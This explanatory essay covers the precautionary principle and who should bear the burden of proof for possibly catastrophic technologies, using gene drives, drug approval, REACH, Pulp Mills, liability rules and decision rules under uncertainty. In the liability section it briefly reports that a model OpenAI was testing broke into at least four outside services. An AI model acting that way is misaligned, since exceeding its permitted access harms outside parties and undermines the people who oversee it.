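# Precaution and the burden of proof for technologies that could cause catastrophe

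## What precaution and burden of proof mean

A precautionary principle is any rule that allows or requires protection against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. The idea entered European environmental agreements in the 1980s. It has since spread to food law and climate policy, and people now argue over whether it should govern advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the argument is about the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence or lose the decision. People disagree over whether those who want to build or release a technology must show that it is safe, or those who fear it must show that it is dangerous.

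A health ministry might have to decide whether to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive to fight malaria. An animal ordinarily passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring, but with a gene drive nearly all of them inherit it, so an alteration that reduces fertility can spread through a wild population and shrink it. In *The Idea of Precaution*, Rippe and Willemsen (2018) give such mosquitoes as an example of what the new genetic techniques may offer, and warn that the chance of serious damage in complex environmental systems is typically uncertain. The release might protect a great many people from malaria, but it might also permanently damage an ecosystem, since the ministry could not recall insects that breed and cross borders.

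The ministry has to answer the application even if the evidence doesn't settle the question either way. The default is what happens while the evidence is insufficient. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the default, so the developers must provide evidence if the technology is not allowed by default, and the objectors must if it is. The standard of proof is how much evidence they need.

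### Rio and Wingspread

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is one of two short texts that have shaped most of the debate. Under its Principle 15, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. States are also to apply precaution according to their capabilities.

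Six years later 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. Their statement, printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm" to human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Decision-makers must act openly and democratically, involve the people the activity may affect, and examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

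The Wingspread group dropped the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage and its condition that measures be cost-effective. Rio had only barred using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures. The Wingspread group called for precautionary measures despite that uncertainty and placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration limits how much proof a state may demand before it protects the environment, but leaves open who has to supply it. Two countries could apply it differently to the gene-drive application. In Country A, anyone may release the insects unless the ministry has reasonable evidence of serious danger, and the ministry acts once it has that evidence, without waiting for proof. In Country B, nobody may release them until the developer has shown, to a set standard, that they are safe. Both countries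 comply with Principle 15, because neither treats missing certainty as a reason to delay protection, but only Country B puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread group asked.

The International Court of Justice read precaution the same way in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina argued that the precautionary approach in a 1975 treaty reversed the burden of proof. The court kept the old rule that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, though it expected Uruguay to help by producing evidence in its possession. The court wrote that a precautionary approach might bear on how to interpret the treaty, but it did not follow that it "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof".

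Principle 15 can still have legal consequences. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of the diligence that international law requires of states. It agreed with an earlier opinion of the law-of-the-sea tribunal that a state fails in this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government can therefore be at fault for ignoring a plausible but unproven risk, even though nobody has to prove in advance that an activity is safe.

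European law contains both arrangements. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives drugs, pesticides and food additives as the standard cases of a reversed burden, in which companies must do the scientific work before they may sell. For products that need no prior approval, a consumer, a citizens' group or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to reverse the burden in particular cases but refused to make that a general rule. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden.

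The Wingspread participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had caused any harm. The organisers wanted those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness". The phrase was poorly chosen, because nobody can prove that an activity will never do harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes this absolute demand as a common misconception, since a reversed burden requires proponents to show safety only up to some threshold. The article adds that whether a burden has been "reversed" depends on where it lay before. Drug companies, for example, ordinarily have to prove their products safe, so requiring that proof from them is not a reversal.

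### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Both texts are about acting on incomplete knowledge, which takes several forms. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, she knows the outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only imprecise ones. Under ignorance, she does not know all the possible outcomes.

Asbestos shows how a hazard can move from one condition to another. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about it to 1898, but the agency classes asbestos as a case of risk, with known diseases and known probabilities, only from 1965. Its example of uncertainty is antibiotics in animal feed, where officials could name the harm (people whose infections resist the same drugs) but not its probability. The chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators and spray cans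 are an example of ignorance. The first comparable warning about them came in 1974, though the agency allows that people may have missed earlier clues. A regulator who approved them in 1960 could hardly have weighed damage to the ozone layer, because it was not a known possibility. Rippe and Willemsen note that specialist writers in French have words for part of this distinction, using *prévention* where the probability of damage is known and *précaution* where it is uncertain.

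Some analysts doubt that uncertainty is a separate condition, since people can always come up with a probability. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) replies that strict uncertainty means having no firm basis for that number. This seems right as far as it goes. A guessed probability can be used in a calculation as easily as a measured one, and the result doesn't show which was used. But most real cases lie somewhere between the textbook conditions, and the ministry's advisers will have a vague sense of the odds without being able to give a figure.

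Vagueness matters because the standard method of choice needs figures. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say the ministry scores a successful release at +100, an ecological disaster at −5,000 and a refusal at zero. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the release is worth

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = +49,

and the ministry should approve. With a 3 per cent chance it is worth

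0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 5,000 = −53,

and the ministry should refuse. The verdict flips at just under 2 per cent. Advisers who cannot tell 1 per cent from 3 have left their minister without an answer, and under ignorance nobody can even write down the whole sum.

The minister could make either of two mistakes: a false alarm, which means restricting something safe, or a missed danger, which means allowing something harmful. With the same evidence, a rule that results in fewer missed dangers will generally result in more false alarms. Reducing both takes better evidence. False alarms can also lead to deaths. If the mosquitoes were safe and the ministry refused to allow their release, some people would die of malaria whom the release would have saved.

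Scientists guard mainly against false alarms, because a mistaken finding distorts later work. A regulator who does the same will tend to miss dangers. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), in *The Precautionary Principle*, give the example of smoking, which people strongly suspected of causing lung cancer long before researchers demonstrated the link conclusively. By then many smokers had died, while others had quit because of the suspicion. The example is persuasive, but it is also an easy case, because smokers gave up little that mattered by quitting and the suspicion turned out to be correct.

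### Three jobs for a precautionary principle

People who agree on these terms can still mean quite different things by "the precautionary principle". Some versions prescribe an action, some set a standard of evidence, and some set rules for how people make decisions.

An action-guiding version of the precautionary principle specifies what a ministry should do. The philosopher David Resnik's version calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, so what it requires depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Maximin is a stricter rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities.

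Versions that set a standard of evidence govern what the ministry may take as its working assumption. For example, toxicologists who find a dose that appears acceptable in animals usually divide it by 100 to set a reference dose for people, so 50 milligrams becomes half a milligram. Critics of this kind of precaution say that people who systematically give more weight to alarming evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world. Its defenders answer that regulators can adopt an assumption without believing it. Toxicologists who divide by 100 are not claiming that humans are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and they can replace the factor when they have better data. This answer works for explicit safety margins like this one, but less well if officials forget that they added the margin.

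Procedural rules, including those on the burden of proof, determine who must supply evidence, which arguments count and who takes part. On one reading, Principle 15 is also a procedural rule, because it excludes a single argument ("we are not yet certain") from the debate. A procedural rule can have effects without banning anything or requiring proof of harm. Under a 1989 Massachusetts law that Raffensperger and colleagues describe, firms using specified quantities of some 900 industrial chemicals had to look regularly for ways to use less and analyse the alternatives, but did not have to adopt any of them. Between 1990 and 1995, companies in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 20 per cent and their emissions by more than two-thirds. These before-and-after figures come from supporters of the law, and we cannot tell from them how much of the fall it caused.

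Distinguishing between rules of action, rules of evidence and burdens of proof clears up many disputes about precaution. The complaint that precaution paralyses concerns rules of action, while the complaint that it corrupts science concerns rules of evidence. A burden of proof determines who loses if no evidence is submitted, but it gives a ministry little guidance when there is plenty of evidence and it conflicts.

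The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to combine the three. In his version, the user specifies a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution, and must reject any combination that would also forbid the precaution. For example, the rule "Never do anything that might lead to mass death" would forbid releasing a gene drive, but it might also forbid refusing to release one, because malaria would continue to kill people.

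### Why catastrophe strains trial and error

Most regulation tolerates some missed dangers because people can correct them later. In *Precautionary principle*, Ekman contrasts precaution with the common habit, in science and public policy, of trying something first and fixing the problems afterwards. A proposed American rule for organic farming followed this habit. It would have let farmers apply a highly soluble nitrogen fertiliser, but required them to stop or change the practice if nitrate levels in a nearby well rose over two or more crop years. The farmer Frederick Kirschenmann, writing with Raffensperger and colleagues, objected that the remedy would come after the damage.

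Many people would accept that method for one well. Somebody tests the water, the farmer stops, and the loss stays local. The method works only if the harm appears early, stays small enough to bear, and leaves people able to do better next time.

Catastrophes can make it impossible to learn from mistakes and correct them. Effects may appear ten or twenty years after exposure, and the European Commission observed that people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure. Damage may also outlast any plausible correction. Climate scientists quoted in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion expect continued emissions to cause many changes that will be irreversible for centuries to millennia. The most extreme disasters would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

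The method still fails if the trial is repeated. On the ministry's scores, a release is worth making only if the chance of disaster is below about 2 per cent. If every release carries the same independent chance, the ministry would need about 150 releases in a row without a disaster to establish, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is below 2 per cent. But if the true chance were 2 per cent, 150 releases would have about a 95 per cent probability of causing at least one disaster.

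That leaves evidence from smaller or contained trials. Even strict prior-approval rules leave room for these. The European Commission, for example, allowed for exceptional use of an unapproved substance in tests. Developers can breed altered mosquitoes in sealed cages for many generations and learn a lot about how the gene spreads. But a cage has no food web or borders, and the harm the objectors fear would happen in the wild.

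## Who must prove what, and how strongly

Suppose the developers bring their cage results to the ministry, and the objectors answer that cage tests reveal little about what would happen in a forest. Each side accuses the other of having proved nothing. Asking who has the burden of proof won't settle the dispute, because the phrase combines four questions: who must supply evidence, what claim it must support, how strong it must be, and what happens in the meantime.

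Governments can combine the answers in many ways. The ministry could make the developers pay for all the research but let them release the insects in the meantime, or it could keep the insects caged while it does the research itself. It can also choose which claim must be supported. "These insects will do no harm" is much harder to support than "these insects will do less harm than the insecticide we spray now" or "the altered gene will die out within twenty generations".

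A rule can put the burden of proof on the developer without demanding certainty. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) picks out three of some twenty definitions in use and ranks them by strictness. Only the strictest, the "super-strong" version, demands certainty. It goes beyond both Rio and Wingspread and forbids a risky activity until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, that is a standard of 100 per cent. Courts set lower standards than this. American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not, and figures for the probability that continental European judges require range from 90 to 99.8 per cent.

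The extreme version of precaution that critics attack does appear in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), which held that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes this passage in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. Nobody fully understands the effects of a new technology, so a government that followed this rule to the letter would never approve one.

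### How the stakes set the standard

If certainty is too much to ask, the ministry still has to decide how much is enough, and it can work this out from what each mistake would cost. Let B be what people gain by going ahead if the technology is safe, H what they lose if it is not, and p the probability that it is not. Holding back counts as zero. Going ahead then has an expected value of

(1 − p) × B − p × H,

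which is negative, so that holding back is better, once p is greater than

B / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. With the ministry's scores of 100 and 5,000, it is 100/5,100, or just under 2 per cent, which is the probability at which the verdict on the mosquitoes changed. If B and H are equal, it is 50 per cent, so the American civil standard suits a dispute in which the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

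B is the loss from a false alarm, and H is the loss from a missed danger. According to a National Academies text, Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should weigh the probability of each mistake and the loss it would cause, and that this works better than trying to avoid only one of them.

Scientists usually set their standard of proof by convention, reporting an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended this threshold in the 1920s because it was convenient, and his printed tables, which listed only selected values to save space, helped it spread. Kaivanto and Kwon object that the threshold stays the same whatever the stakes. A regulator who waits for a statistically significant finding of harm uses the same standard for a skin cream as for a gene drive. Kaivanto and Kwon see the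 precautionary principle as a simple rule that compensates for this by getting officials to act roughly as they would if they had worked out the right threshold.

Their method also shows how strong a developer's evidence must be. Suppose B is 1, H is 99, and officials initially put the chance of harm at 10 per cent. To bring that estimate below 1 per cent, the developer needs evidence that is more than 11 times as likely to turn up if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous. If officials start at 50 per cent, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely. Sometimes no feasible test could produce evidence that strong, and officials should then restrict the technology whatever the test shows.

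A useful test gives the ministry a third choice besides release and refusal. Dekay, Small and colleagues (2002), in *Risk-based decision analysis in support of precautionary policies*, describe a model with two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a cage trial costs 2 on the ministry's scale and flags 90 per cent of dangerous designs but also 10 per cent of safe ones. The ministry should then approve without a trial if the probability of disaster is below about 0.3 per cent, refuse without a trial if it is above about 15 per cent, and otherwise run the trial and follow the result. So a decent test makes it harder to justify either immediate approval or immediate refusal. But the objectors may think that cage trials reveal almost nothing about the wild. On that view, the two thresholds converge towards the original 2 per cent, and the trial is a waste of money. Dekay and colleagues point out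 that parties can disagree about the right decision because they disagree about how accurate the test is, or about what holding back would gain and lose.

When the possible harm is catastrophic, a standard of proof that rises with the stakes can require near certainty. If H is a million times B, the developers must show that the probability of disaster is below about one in a million. Establishing that at 95 per cent confidence through repeated trials alone would take about three million releases without a disaster. Developers in this position would do better to show that H is smaller, for example because the insects cannot leave a particular island or because a second release would reverse the first.

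All this assumes that somebody can estimate p. If everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was 5 per cent, the ministry would refuse, and it would hardly matter who had supplied the evidence. The burden of proof matters most when there is no agreed figure. Suppose competent estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a range that includes the 2 per cent threshold. Country A, which allows releases by default, will go ahead, and Country B, which forbids them by default, will not, although both have the same evidence, stakes and threshold.

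### Reasons for putting the burden on the proponent

The usual argument for making the developer supply the evidence is that the developer knows more about the technology than the regulator does. A company that bred the insects knows things about them that the ministry could learn only slowly and at great expense. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, describe the same gap in artificial intelligence. Providers know what data and methods went into a system, and trade-secret law often lets them keep this secret. A regulator who can only test the system sees a limited sample of its behaviour, and may reach a different conclusion from the next sample.

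Singh and colleagues look for rules that lead firms with bad systems to stay out of the market. A firm pays a fee to enter and earns more or less depending on how its system performs in tests, so a firm with a bad system expects to lose money. They prove that such a scheme can work only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. Many sensible-looking rules break this condition. Suppose a system must be at least 70 per cent accurate for men and 70 per cent for women. One model scores 90 and 60, another 60 and 90, and both fail. A firm that picks between them at random for each user scores 75 and 75 and passes, though it has improved neither model. So whoever has the burden of proof, someone other than the firm should carefully choose the claim to be proved. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that AI developers now choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and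 judge their own safeguards.

The burden of proof also affects whether anyone gathers the evidence. If a product is legal until someone proves it harmful, a company that studies the product's dangers can only lose by what it finds. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that companies may then deliberately avoid looking. A company that must show its product is safe before selling it has a strong reason to do the research.

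Another argument is that fairness requires people to justify the risks they impose on others, though they may not need to justify risks they run themselves for their own benefit. Simon Caney, a philosopher cited in the same encyclopedia, argues that affluent people who continue to emit greenhouse gases get nearly all the benefit, while the worst effects fall on the poor. The argument is strong when different people benefit and bear the risk, but it is weaker for the mosquitoes, since many of the families who would live with the ecological risk now live with malaria.

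The other common reason for putting the burden of proof on a firm is that it stands to profit from approval, so it can afford to pay for the research. But the prospect of profit also gives the firm a reason to gamble on the result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is a placebo but expects to make $1 billion if the regulator approves it. If the regulator accepts any result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, the company has about a 5 per cent chance of approval, and its expected profit is $40 million after the cost of the trial.

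A higher standard of proof removes a company's temptation to seek approval for a drug it knows doesn't work. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) assumes that a company spends $50 million on its trials, and considers a lenient rule that requires only one success in two trials. A placebo would pass 4.94 per cent of the time, so testing one would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than about $1 billion. According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the normal American requirement is two successful trials at the one-in-twenty level, or a single robust trial across several centres at one in two hundred. Half of all chance results make a drug look worse, so a placebo has about a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial and a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. At the same trial cost, testing a placebo under the two-trial requirement would be profitable only if approval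 were worth more than $80 billion. The right standard therefore depends on how much the company could gain from approval, as well as on the possible harm to the public.

### Sharing the burden

Arcuri's proposal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, divides the burden of proof between the two sides. People who want to restrict an activity must first offer some evidence, though not proof, that it might do serious or irreversible harm. Its proponents must then supply specified information to get approval. In the mosquito case, objectors might have to show that local bats feed heavily on the species in question, and the developers would have to find out what the bats would eat instead. Developers would therefore have to address fears that have some basis, but not every fear that anyone can imagine. Arcuri argues in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions*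 (2007) that such mild precaution makes people learn more about a technology without halting it.

Much depends on the amount of evidence objectors must produce. Sunstein interprets the precautionary principle as setting a "minimal" first burden and then creating something close to a presumption in favour of strict regulation. On those terms, sharing the burden of proof hardly differs from fully reversing it, because a determined objector can nearly always find one worrying study. A regulator who really wants to share the burden has to say in advance what evidence would be enough to raise a concern and what would be enough to answer it.

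Economists have asked who can find the evidence most cheaply. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its dangers. The more the firm spends on safety research, the less likely it is to get the product to work. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, when it can investigate, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or ban the product without proof.

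Whether it helps to let a regulator ban a product without proof depends on the product's expected harm. If the harm is smaller than the product's value to consumers, the regulator would not want a ban. If the harm is larger than the product's total value, including the firm's profit, the regulator should have the power to ban it. If the harm falls between these two values, Figueroa and colleagues would withhold the power, because they assume that the regulator cares about consumers but ignores profits, and so would ban some products that are worth having overall.

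They also found that rules that lead the regulator to decide well will stop the firm from doing any safety research. When the expected harm is moderate, the product stays on sale if no one proves it dangerous, and proof would only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is large, the firm could avoid a ban by showing that the actual harm is tolerable. But the regulator will investigate hard enough only if it can collect fines that take the firm's whole profit, and then the firm gains nothing by avoiding the ban. Lawmakers who want the firm to do research must therefore accept some bad decisions by the regulator. They must keep fines below the maximum and let the regulator ban products whose harm may turn out to be tolerable. In a numerical example where the product is worth 1 to consumers and 2 in total, this trade-off is not worthwhile at an expected harm of 1.49, but it is at 1.65,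 where the firm puts 38 per cent of its resources into safety research.

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that requiring prior approval, which puts the whole burden of proof on the firm, is inefficient. This conclusion does not carry over to catastrophes, because their model assumes, for simplicity, that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates and that a ban prevents any further harm. If a ministry released a gene drive before investigating it, the gene drive could do harm during the investigation and keep spreading after a ban.

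### Drugs, chemicals and a river

Existing law answers the four questions in quite different ways.

| Arrangement | Who supplies evidence | Of what claim | How strong | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The company | The drug is safe and works | Usually two successful trials, or one under a stricter test | No sales |
| EU chemicals registration | The manufacturer or importer | What the substance's hazards are and how users can control them | A complete file | No sales of a tonne or more a year |
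| *Pulp Mills* | Whichever state asserts a fact | For Argentina, that the mill polluted the river | Enough to convince the court | The mill runs |
| Strict liability | The injured person | The activity caused the injury | More likely than not | The activity goes on |

Drug approval comes closest to a full reversal of the burden of proof, though the default can switch from prohibiting sale to allowing it partway through the process. The US Food and Drug Administration lets companies sell some drugs under accelerated approval while further evidence comes in.

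The European Union's chemicals regulation of 2006, known as REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". It mainly requires companies to provide information about their substances, rather than proof that they are safe. The European Chemicals Agency does not certify that a registered substance is safe. To restrict a substance, public authorities generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk, and they can use the company's own data to do so. For a shorter list of especially worrying substances, the company must apply for permission and show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In practice, the EU shares the burden of proof much as Arcuri suggested, and it shifts more of the burden to the company as the evidence of danger grows.

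In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof, and it also rejected Argentina's fallback argument that the treaty placed the burden equally on both states. The court found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties to protect the river, but had breached its duty to co-operate with Argentina and the joint river commission while it planned the mills. Argentina did not have to prove pollution to establish that breach. A duty to inform and consult can therefore protect people who could never prove the harm itself.

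Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, nevertheless sees the burden shifting in this field. That may be true under particular treaties, but the court did not support the idea that precaution shifts the burden automatically. The setting also matters, because a ministry that issues licences can refuse by default when nobody may act without its permission, but sovereign states need no such licence.

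### Paying afterwards

Some people would rather allow a technology and make its owner pay for any damage. American law already does this for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Anyone who sets off a blast is strictly liable, which means they must pay for the damage even if they were careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants the same rule for advanced AI, after a model that OpenAI was testing broke into at least four outside services.

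Under the proposal, a judge would not have to work out what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. A firm that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to learn about them beforehand, a result that Figueroa and colleagues trace to Steven Shavell's 1992 work. Strict liability spares victims from having to prove carelessness, but they must still show who caused the harm, which can be hard. OpenAI itself took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches.

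A firm that causes a catastrophe cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose again that B = 1 and H = 99, and that the firm collects the whole benefit. If it could pay for all the damage, it would weigh the same benefit and harm as society and stop at the same 1 per cent probability of disaster. But if everything it owns is worth 4, a disaster costs it 4 instead of 99, so it will go ahead until the probability reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. Between 1 and 20 per cent, the firm has good reason to take a gamble that is bad for society. Tripling the damages would not change its behaviour, because the original damages would already bankrupt it.

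Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, since it adds the insurer's money to the firm's. But insurers also run out of money, and a payment is useless if nobody survives to receive it. Porcaro accepts that his proposal does not deal with existential risk. He adds that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, so it may not cover stolen data. More liability may also not always mean more safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), new liability for an AI provider raises safety spending directly but lowers it indirectly, and either effect can be larger. Figueroa and colleagues summarise an earlier model, from 2011, in which prior authorisation is the better choice where harm is likely and the law limits how much a firm can pay. Most potential catastrophes meet the second condition, because bankruptcy sets a limit even if the law does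 not.

Liability also leaves out the harm done by false alarms. Kaivanto and Kwon note that under common law a drug company may have to pay for a harmful vaccine but not for failing to make a useful one. Similarly, a ministry that refuses the mosquitoes is unlikely to be sued over later deaths from malaria.

### Should expected value replace the burden?

The essayist Brian Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that any strong presumption, whether of safety or of danger, leads to extreme conclusions. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who must assume the worst until somebody proves otherwise would have to spend as much effort controlling B as controlling A.

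His other example is paper mills that bleach with chlorine, which produces dioxin, a potent carcinogen. Suppose someone invents a bleach that is just as cheap and effective but has unstudied by-products. These are very probably less harmful than dioxin, so the mills should switch. Yet someone who assumes the worst about the by-products has no reason to prefer the new bleach. Tomasik would have regulators estimate probabilities, perhaps 0.9 that A causes cancer and 0.4 that B does, and compare expected values. He admits that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks treating both as 1 is even more arbitrary.

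This objection works against the rule he describes, which he says is a popular simplification. It is much weaker against a burden of proof with a sensible standard and a sensible claim. A regulator can ask both pesticide makers for evidence, and the maker of B will meet the standard sooner if studies keep finding no harm. The maker of the new bleach only has to show that the bleach is probably no worse than chlorine.

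Defenders of the burden can also object that the 0.4 rests on a single preliminary study. If B is legal until someone proves it harmful, its maker has little reason to pay for a second. An expected-value calculation uses the available evidence but does not require anyone to produce more. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls treating real uncertainty as though it came with the known odds of a casino the "tuxedo fallacy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this idea to people who assign equal probabilities to outcomes they know nothing about, which gives them only an illusion of control.

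The estimates may also be biased, since they often come from people with money at stake. With B = 1 and H = 99, a technology with a true 5 per cent chance of disaster has an expected value of −4. If its developer puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, the expected value appears to be +0.5 and the regulator approves it. If objectors exaggerate and persuade the regulator to refuse a technology with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, society loses about 0.9. In this example, the mistaken approval does more than four times as much damage as the mistaken refusal. That supports putting the burden on developers, unless mistaken refusals are more than four times as common as mistaken approvals, which can't be settled without evidence.

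Someone on Tomasik's side could reply that a good analyst would correct for the bias by raising the developer's estimate. That is right in principle, but officials seldom know how much to raise it. Kaivanto and Kwon also doubt that public debate can sustain such explicit calculations, though they think it can sustain a simple rule. On this view, a burden of proof is a crude correction for estimates the regulator can't easily check, and the case for it weakens as independent evidence improves.

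Tomasik's position on transformative technologies is close to that of the people he criticises. He recommends great caution with molecular nanotechnology, because if it works people could have it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, while a failure could do lasting damage. His one reservation is that careful people may need to develop defences before careless ones get ahead. His caution depends on the estimate that little is lost by waiting. If much would be lost, he would have to be less cautious, whereas a regulator with a fixed standard of proof would still refuse approval.

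## Choosing when the odds are unknown

The threshold in the mosquito case helps only people who can estimate roughly how likely a disaster is. Decision theorists have other rules for people who can't. In 2000 the ecological economist Robert Costanza and seven colleagues applied one of these rules to the question of how far humanity should rely on technology to solve its environmental problems.

Costanza and colleagues began with two camps, technological optimists and technological sceptics. Optimists expect invention to overcome any natural limits. The economist Julian Simon, an extreme example, wrote that people already had the technology to feed, clothe and supply energy to a growing population for the next seven billion years. Sceptics think the Earth can support only so much human activity, and that invention will raise that limit less than optimists hope. Nobody can be sure which camp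 is right until it is too late to choose a policy accordingly. Costanza and colleagues therefore set out what each camp's policy would lead to if that camp were right and if it were wrong.

| | Optimists are right | Sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic policy | High | Disaster |
| Sceptical policy | Good | Very good |

Sceptical policy slows growth somewhat needlessly if the optimists are right, but if the sceptics are right, it leads people to learn to live well within the planet's limits. Optimistic policy does irreversible damage if the sceptics are right. Costanza and colleagues recommend maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad, because nobody knows the probabilities and humanity can play the game only once. The worst result of sceptical policy is Good and the worst result of optimistic policy is Disaster, so maximin favours sceptical policy.

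Costanza and colleagues argue that governments can protect ecosystems as if the sceptics were right, keep encouraging new technology, and relax that protection once somebody shows that technology can replace what nature provides. This is their reply to optimists, who may object that the policy takes the sceptics' side before they have proved anything. Governments need to take that side only provisionally, much as people buy fire insurance without predicting a fire.

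But this argument does not support everything Costanza and colleagues ask for elsewhere. They would require anyone whose activity might harm the environment to show that it will have no adverse effects, which nobody can do. A provisional policy can also be expensive while it lasts, and the label "Good" does not specify how expensive.

### Putting numbers in the table

Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes, so the four labels are enough. Other rules also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose High is worth 100, Very good 80, Good 60 and Disaster 0.

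The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. If the optimists are right, optimistic policy is best, and a government that chose sceptical policy falls short by 100 − 60 = 40. If the sceptics are right, a government that chose optimistic policy falls short by 80 − 0 = 80.

| | Regret if optimists are right | Regret if sceptics are right | Largest regret |
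|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic policy | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Sceptical policy | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret therefore favours sceptical policy, as maximin does. Expected value favours it only if q, the probability that the sceptics are right, is high enough. Optimistic policy has an expected value of 100 × (1 − q), and sceptical policy has one of 60 × (1 − q) + 80 × q. Sceptical policy is better when q is above one third, so an optimist who gives the sceptics a one-in-five chance of being right would still choose optimistic policy on expected value.

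A score of 0 seems too mild for the collapse of the ecosystems that people depend on. If Disaster scores −1,000, the threshold falls to 40/1,120, or about 3.6 per cent. An optimist would then have to be more than 96 per cent sure of being right for optimistic policy to be the better bet. This is a stronger argument for provisional caution than maximin, because it applies even to people who think the sceptics are probably wrong.

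If Disaster returns to 0 and Good falls from 60 to 1, unnecessary caution forfeits nearly everything the technology could have brought. Maximin still favours sceptical policy, because 1 is more than 0. A government that followed it would give up 99 points in the optimists' world to improve its worst case by one point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a small difference between worst cases may matter a great deal if it crosses some threshold, such as survival, but without such a threshold the choice looks absurd.

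Minimax regret switches to the optimistic policy, because its largest regret is now 80, compared with 99 for the sceptical policy. The switch happens when Good drops below 20. The sceptical policy now has the higher expected value only if the sceptics have more than a 55 per cent chance of being right.

Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, whom the encyclopedia cites, prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that caution gives up. They recommend measures that are useful even if the feared danger never comes, such as climate policies that also improve the local environment. These measures raise the value of Good, so a government has less to regret if the optimists are right.

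### A dying lake

The two rules can disagree even when nobody is exaggerating the numbers. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Some scientists think adding iron acetate to the water would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die regardless. Everyone agrees that the iron acetate would do some harm to animals that drink from the lake. Hansson scores that harm at −5 and the death of the lake at −12.

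| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

(The encyclopedia prints the first entry as 5, but its own table of regrets requires −5.)

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome (−12) is better than the treatment's (−17). Minimax regret favours treating the lake, because treatment could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than treatment. Hansson sides with maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case, which here is a dead lake with sick animals around it.

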